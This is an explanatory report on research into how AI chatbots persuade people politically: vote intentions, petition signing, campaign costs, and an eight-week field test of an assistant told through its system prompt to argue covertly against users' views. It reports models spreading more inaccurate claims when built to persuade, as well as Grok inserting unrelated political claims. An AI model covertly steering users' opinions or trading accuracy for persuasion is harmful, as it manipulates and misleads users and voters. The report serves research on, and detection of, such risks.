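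The researchers then used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. That version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

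Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, strategy and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, so a million such conversations would spread nearly seven million inaccurate claims, even if nobody had told the model to lie.

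The false claims are probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, however, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

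### Voters and candidates

Chatbots have a smaller effect on opinions of presidential candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, knowing it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, 2025). Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These are average shifts on a 100-point scale of preference, not the percentage of voters who switched sides.

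David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Science in Poland reported that it was about four times the effect of advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effect on about 1,500 Canadians was nearly three times the American one, perhaps because the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, had entered electoral politics only months earlier. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. These results fit the evidence that campaign contact persuades far better when voters have no party label or familiar candidate to rely on.

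Chatbots were again most persuasive when they used facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that conversations about policy persuaded more than conversations about personality. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents, despite instructions to stick to facts. A company that offered every party the same chatbot could therefore unintentionally mislead one party's audience more than another's.

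### Getting people to act

People's ratings of their opinions on a scale may be a poor predictor of their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They recruited 14,779 British adults, most of whom talked to a model that urged them to sign. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and e-mail address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

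The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, they also made people 6.1 points more likely to give their charity earnings to that organisation instead of another. Support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies did best for signatures, at 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

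Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the petition, while most changes of opinion came from people who did not. A sympathiser who signs only because of a chatbot counts as a convert even though their opinion hasn't changed, and a study of attitudes would miss them. This could matter a great deal for harm, since someone who wants an audience to act may not need to change anyone's beliefs. But signing a petition is quick and free, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects would extend to more demanding acts, such as getting vaccinated.

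### Against expert persuaders

In the 2026 contest that AI won against elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human side several advantages. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public, kept the best 87, and hired 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations of this kind. Over four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The tournament winners moved opinions by 7.2 points and the canvassers by 6.9, about half as much as AI. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

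The researchers coached 43 of the debaters by showing them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results. Making the AI write short messages at human speed removed its advantage. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the restriction, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

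AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of argument it supplies. A typical conversation had six turns, so the AI would have supplied roughly 1,800 words of argument in 14 minutes. Participants in a paid study will read that much, but most people scrolling through a feed probably won't, so the amount of text that gives AI its high conversion rate may also limit its reach.

Readers also don't reliably filter out false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

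AI was also better than canvassers at raising money in the fourth experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

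### What it costs to start a conversation

In every experiment so far, researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried to work out what a campaign would have to spend to get people to have the same conversations. They first compared a chatbot with videos in two survey experiments. In the first, with 5,198 participants, either a chatbot or a teacher in a three-minute video argued that illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. The second, with 5,267 participants, compared a chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and the chatbot again did no better.

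If the two persuade equally well, the cheaper one is whichever costs less to put in front of people. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements to recruit people and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including 5 cents for running the model. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, each convert would cost $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost per convert to $53. Recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per convert. Almost all the money went on recruiting people, and only about 1 to 2% on running the model, so making AI cheaper would hardly change these costs.

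Political practitioners told Chen and colleagues that showing an unskippable YouTube advertisement 1,000 times cost about $50 in the 2024 election, or $0.05 per view. The researchers also asked 12 experts how much of the videos' effect would remain outside a forced-exposure experiment. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest figure. With a 5% conversion rate under forced exposure, that gives $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01), or $100 per convert. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would remain.

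The comparison depends almost entirely on that choice, as the table shows.

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Cost per convert, advertisement | Cost per convert, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 60% (highest expert) | $1.70 | $80–120 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% (lowest expert) | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

Chen and colleagues compare the advertisement in the bottom row with the chatbot in the top row. If 14% of the advertisement's effect survives, which is the median expert's figure, it costs about $7 per convert, less than even a chatbot that keeps its full effect. The advertisement is cheaper than that chatbot as long as more than about 2% of its effect survives.

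The chatbot's experimental results may need a smaller discount than the advertisement's, because someone who chooses to start a conversation and types replies is paying attention, while someone waiting for a video to end may not be. But Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people from Meta, so some discount is probably right.

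Evidence from real elections partly supports the low figure for advertisements. Allcott and colleagues' very uncertain estimate is that $1,000 of Facebook advertising gains 14 net votes, or about $71 per vote. The figure they cite for television is equivalent to about $167 per vote. Both are much closer to $100 than to $7. But presidential votes are unusually hard to change, so the cost of persuading someone about an unfamiliar policy could be far lower.

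Reaching a large audience was even harder. The table tracks the Meta campaign that offered $1, and its last row is based on an assumed effect of 5 percentage points.

| Stage | People | Share of those who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advertisement | 8,253 | 100% |
| Sent the chatbot at least one message | 102 | 1.2% |
| Sent at least two messages | 73 | 0.9% |
| Changed their minds (expected) | 3.65 | 0.04% |

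That is about one convert for every 2,300 people who saw the advertisement. A YouTube advertisement that kept 1% of its effect would convert 0.05% of viewers, or 1 in 2,000. The chatbot is a hundred times as effective per conversation as the video would be per viewer, but fewer than 1 in 100 people have the conversation, so the two would convert almost the same share of the people who see an advertisement.

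Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the same advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 converts. At the same prices, that would cost roughly $4 million, which a national campaign could easily afford. It would probably cost more in practice, because the people most willing to chat would respond first. The advertisements also came from a university, which people tend to trust more than a campaign.

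Public disapproval could be another obstacle. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. In both countries, people judged contact through a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than contact with a human, and trusted the organisation behind it less. AI did consistently worse on five measures, but willingness to take part was not one of them, so disapproval may not keep people away. The participants also only imagined the contact.

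### A covertly persuasive assistant

People start conversations with a popular chatbot on their own, so the company that runs it doesn't need to advertise to reach them. The company could tell the chatbot to include political arguments in its answers. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This was so clumsy that people noticed at once, but a subtler attempt might go unnoticed.

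Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested subtler persuasion in a field experiment. They built an assistant with common features such as web search and voice conversations, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had spent at least four weeks getting used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version that covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. The other 1,738 used an unmodified version. At the end, 632 of the people using the unmodified version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and everyone else in the experiment chatted about autumn.

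The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. They told the covert assistant to raise it at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

Even so, the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everybody's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Overall, the subject came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

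The table compares the results, with 95% ranges where reported. The third row treats support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in votes, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
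| Typical number of words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect on attitudes was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the predicted direction. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect, and there was no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assistant argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the arguments affected only people who heard them, the effect on those people was about 0.068 standard deviations:

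0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.034

Low reception of the message halved its effect, and the remaining fivefold difference came from what happened after people received it. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as people with few openings, but they were no more persuaded.

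Timing probably accounts for some of the difference too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, although Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison is not causal. They dropped a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. If it faded as much in a month as the effect of the GPT-4o conversations did, it would have fallen to about 0.14 standard deviations, or four times the overall covert effect instead of ten.

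An earlier test on the same platform suggests that a covert instruction works much better when people are already discussing the subject. During the introductory weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. One version of the assistant covertly argued that social media was good for mental health, while another gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later and was no longer detectable after nine weeks.

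Some people noticed the covert arguments about basic income. They rated the assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 higher for bias, than users of the unmodified version did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. A company that made its assistant argue more forcefully would presumably change more minds but also lose more users.

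### What one percentage point means at scale

Suppose a company gave the same covert instruction to a chatbot used by 100 million voters. An effect of one percentage point would be a million votes, but the 95% range runs from a loss of 1.6 million to a gain of 3.7 million, because scaling up multiplies the error as well as the estimate. The experiment is consistent with the instruction backfiring, having no effect, or changing enough votes to decide almost any national election. To narrow the range to 100,000 votes either way, the experiment would have needed about 1.8 million people in its final survey instead of 2,566.

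Even the central estimate of a million votes is too high for a company with a single cause. The assistant in the experiment argued against whatever each person believed, so almost everyone was a possible convert. A company that favoured basic income would have fewer people to convert, because many of its users would already agree with it. In the experiment, about 40% of participants were opposed to basic income or neutral at the start. If the same share of 100 million users were opposed or neutral, the estimate would fall to 400,000 votes, with a range from a loss of 640,000 to a gain of about 1.5 million.

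Velez and colleagues list other reasons why the real effect could be smaller. They studied one obscure issue that politicians from both parties have supported in some form, and they expect opinions to move less on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. The payments and suggested topics also created more openings than ordinary use would. They e-mailed 4.97 million voters to find 4,423 participants, fewer than 1 in 1,000, so the participants may not resemble ordinary users.

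The effect could also be larger than the experiment suggests. The instruction was deliberately restrained and only added a paragraph to the assistant's system prompt. A company could train the whole model to persuade, and could also steer it towards biased sources. Participants had used the assistant only briefly, and they knew the study might show them persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

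### How often people raise politics themselves

A chatbot has its best chance to persuade when the user brings up politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an analysis by the Free Systems newsletter, uses Anthropic's published data on conversations with its chatbot in April and May 2026. Politics made up about 0.5% of conversations in the United States, ranking 66th out of 189 subjects, as common as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states with primary elections in May, the share of political conversations rose by about a fifth.

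The share of conversations that count as political depends heavily on the definition of politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. Only 0.51% were about elections and voting, and users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in about 0.01%. But 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in some way. These shares may differ for other chatbots, since many people use Claude mainly for work.

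Small shares can still mean many conversations. If 100 million people each had ten conversations a week, there would be about 5 million weekly conversations on elections (0.51%) and 100,000 requests for advice on how to vote (0.01%). Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be unusually interested in it and therefore hard to persuade. That is probably true of someone who wants to argue about the president, but a person who asks a chatbot which candidate to support for county judge has probably not decided and may hear no other argument before voting. A biased answer could have a high conversion rate among such people, and a few hundred votes may be enough to decide a local contest.

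### Developers' rules

AI developers have disagreed about whether large-scale manipulation belongs in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's framework originally covered persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticise the company for basing its o1 model's "medium risk" rating in 2024 mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, which is a poor guide to whether messages change minds. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. Developers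 revise these documents often, so either position may have changed since. Velez and colleagues recommend that tests of persuasion risk also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. They also say that outsiders could detect a covert campaign by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers become more political.
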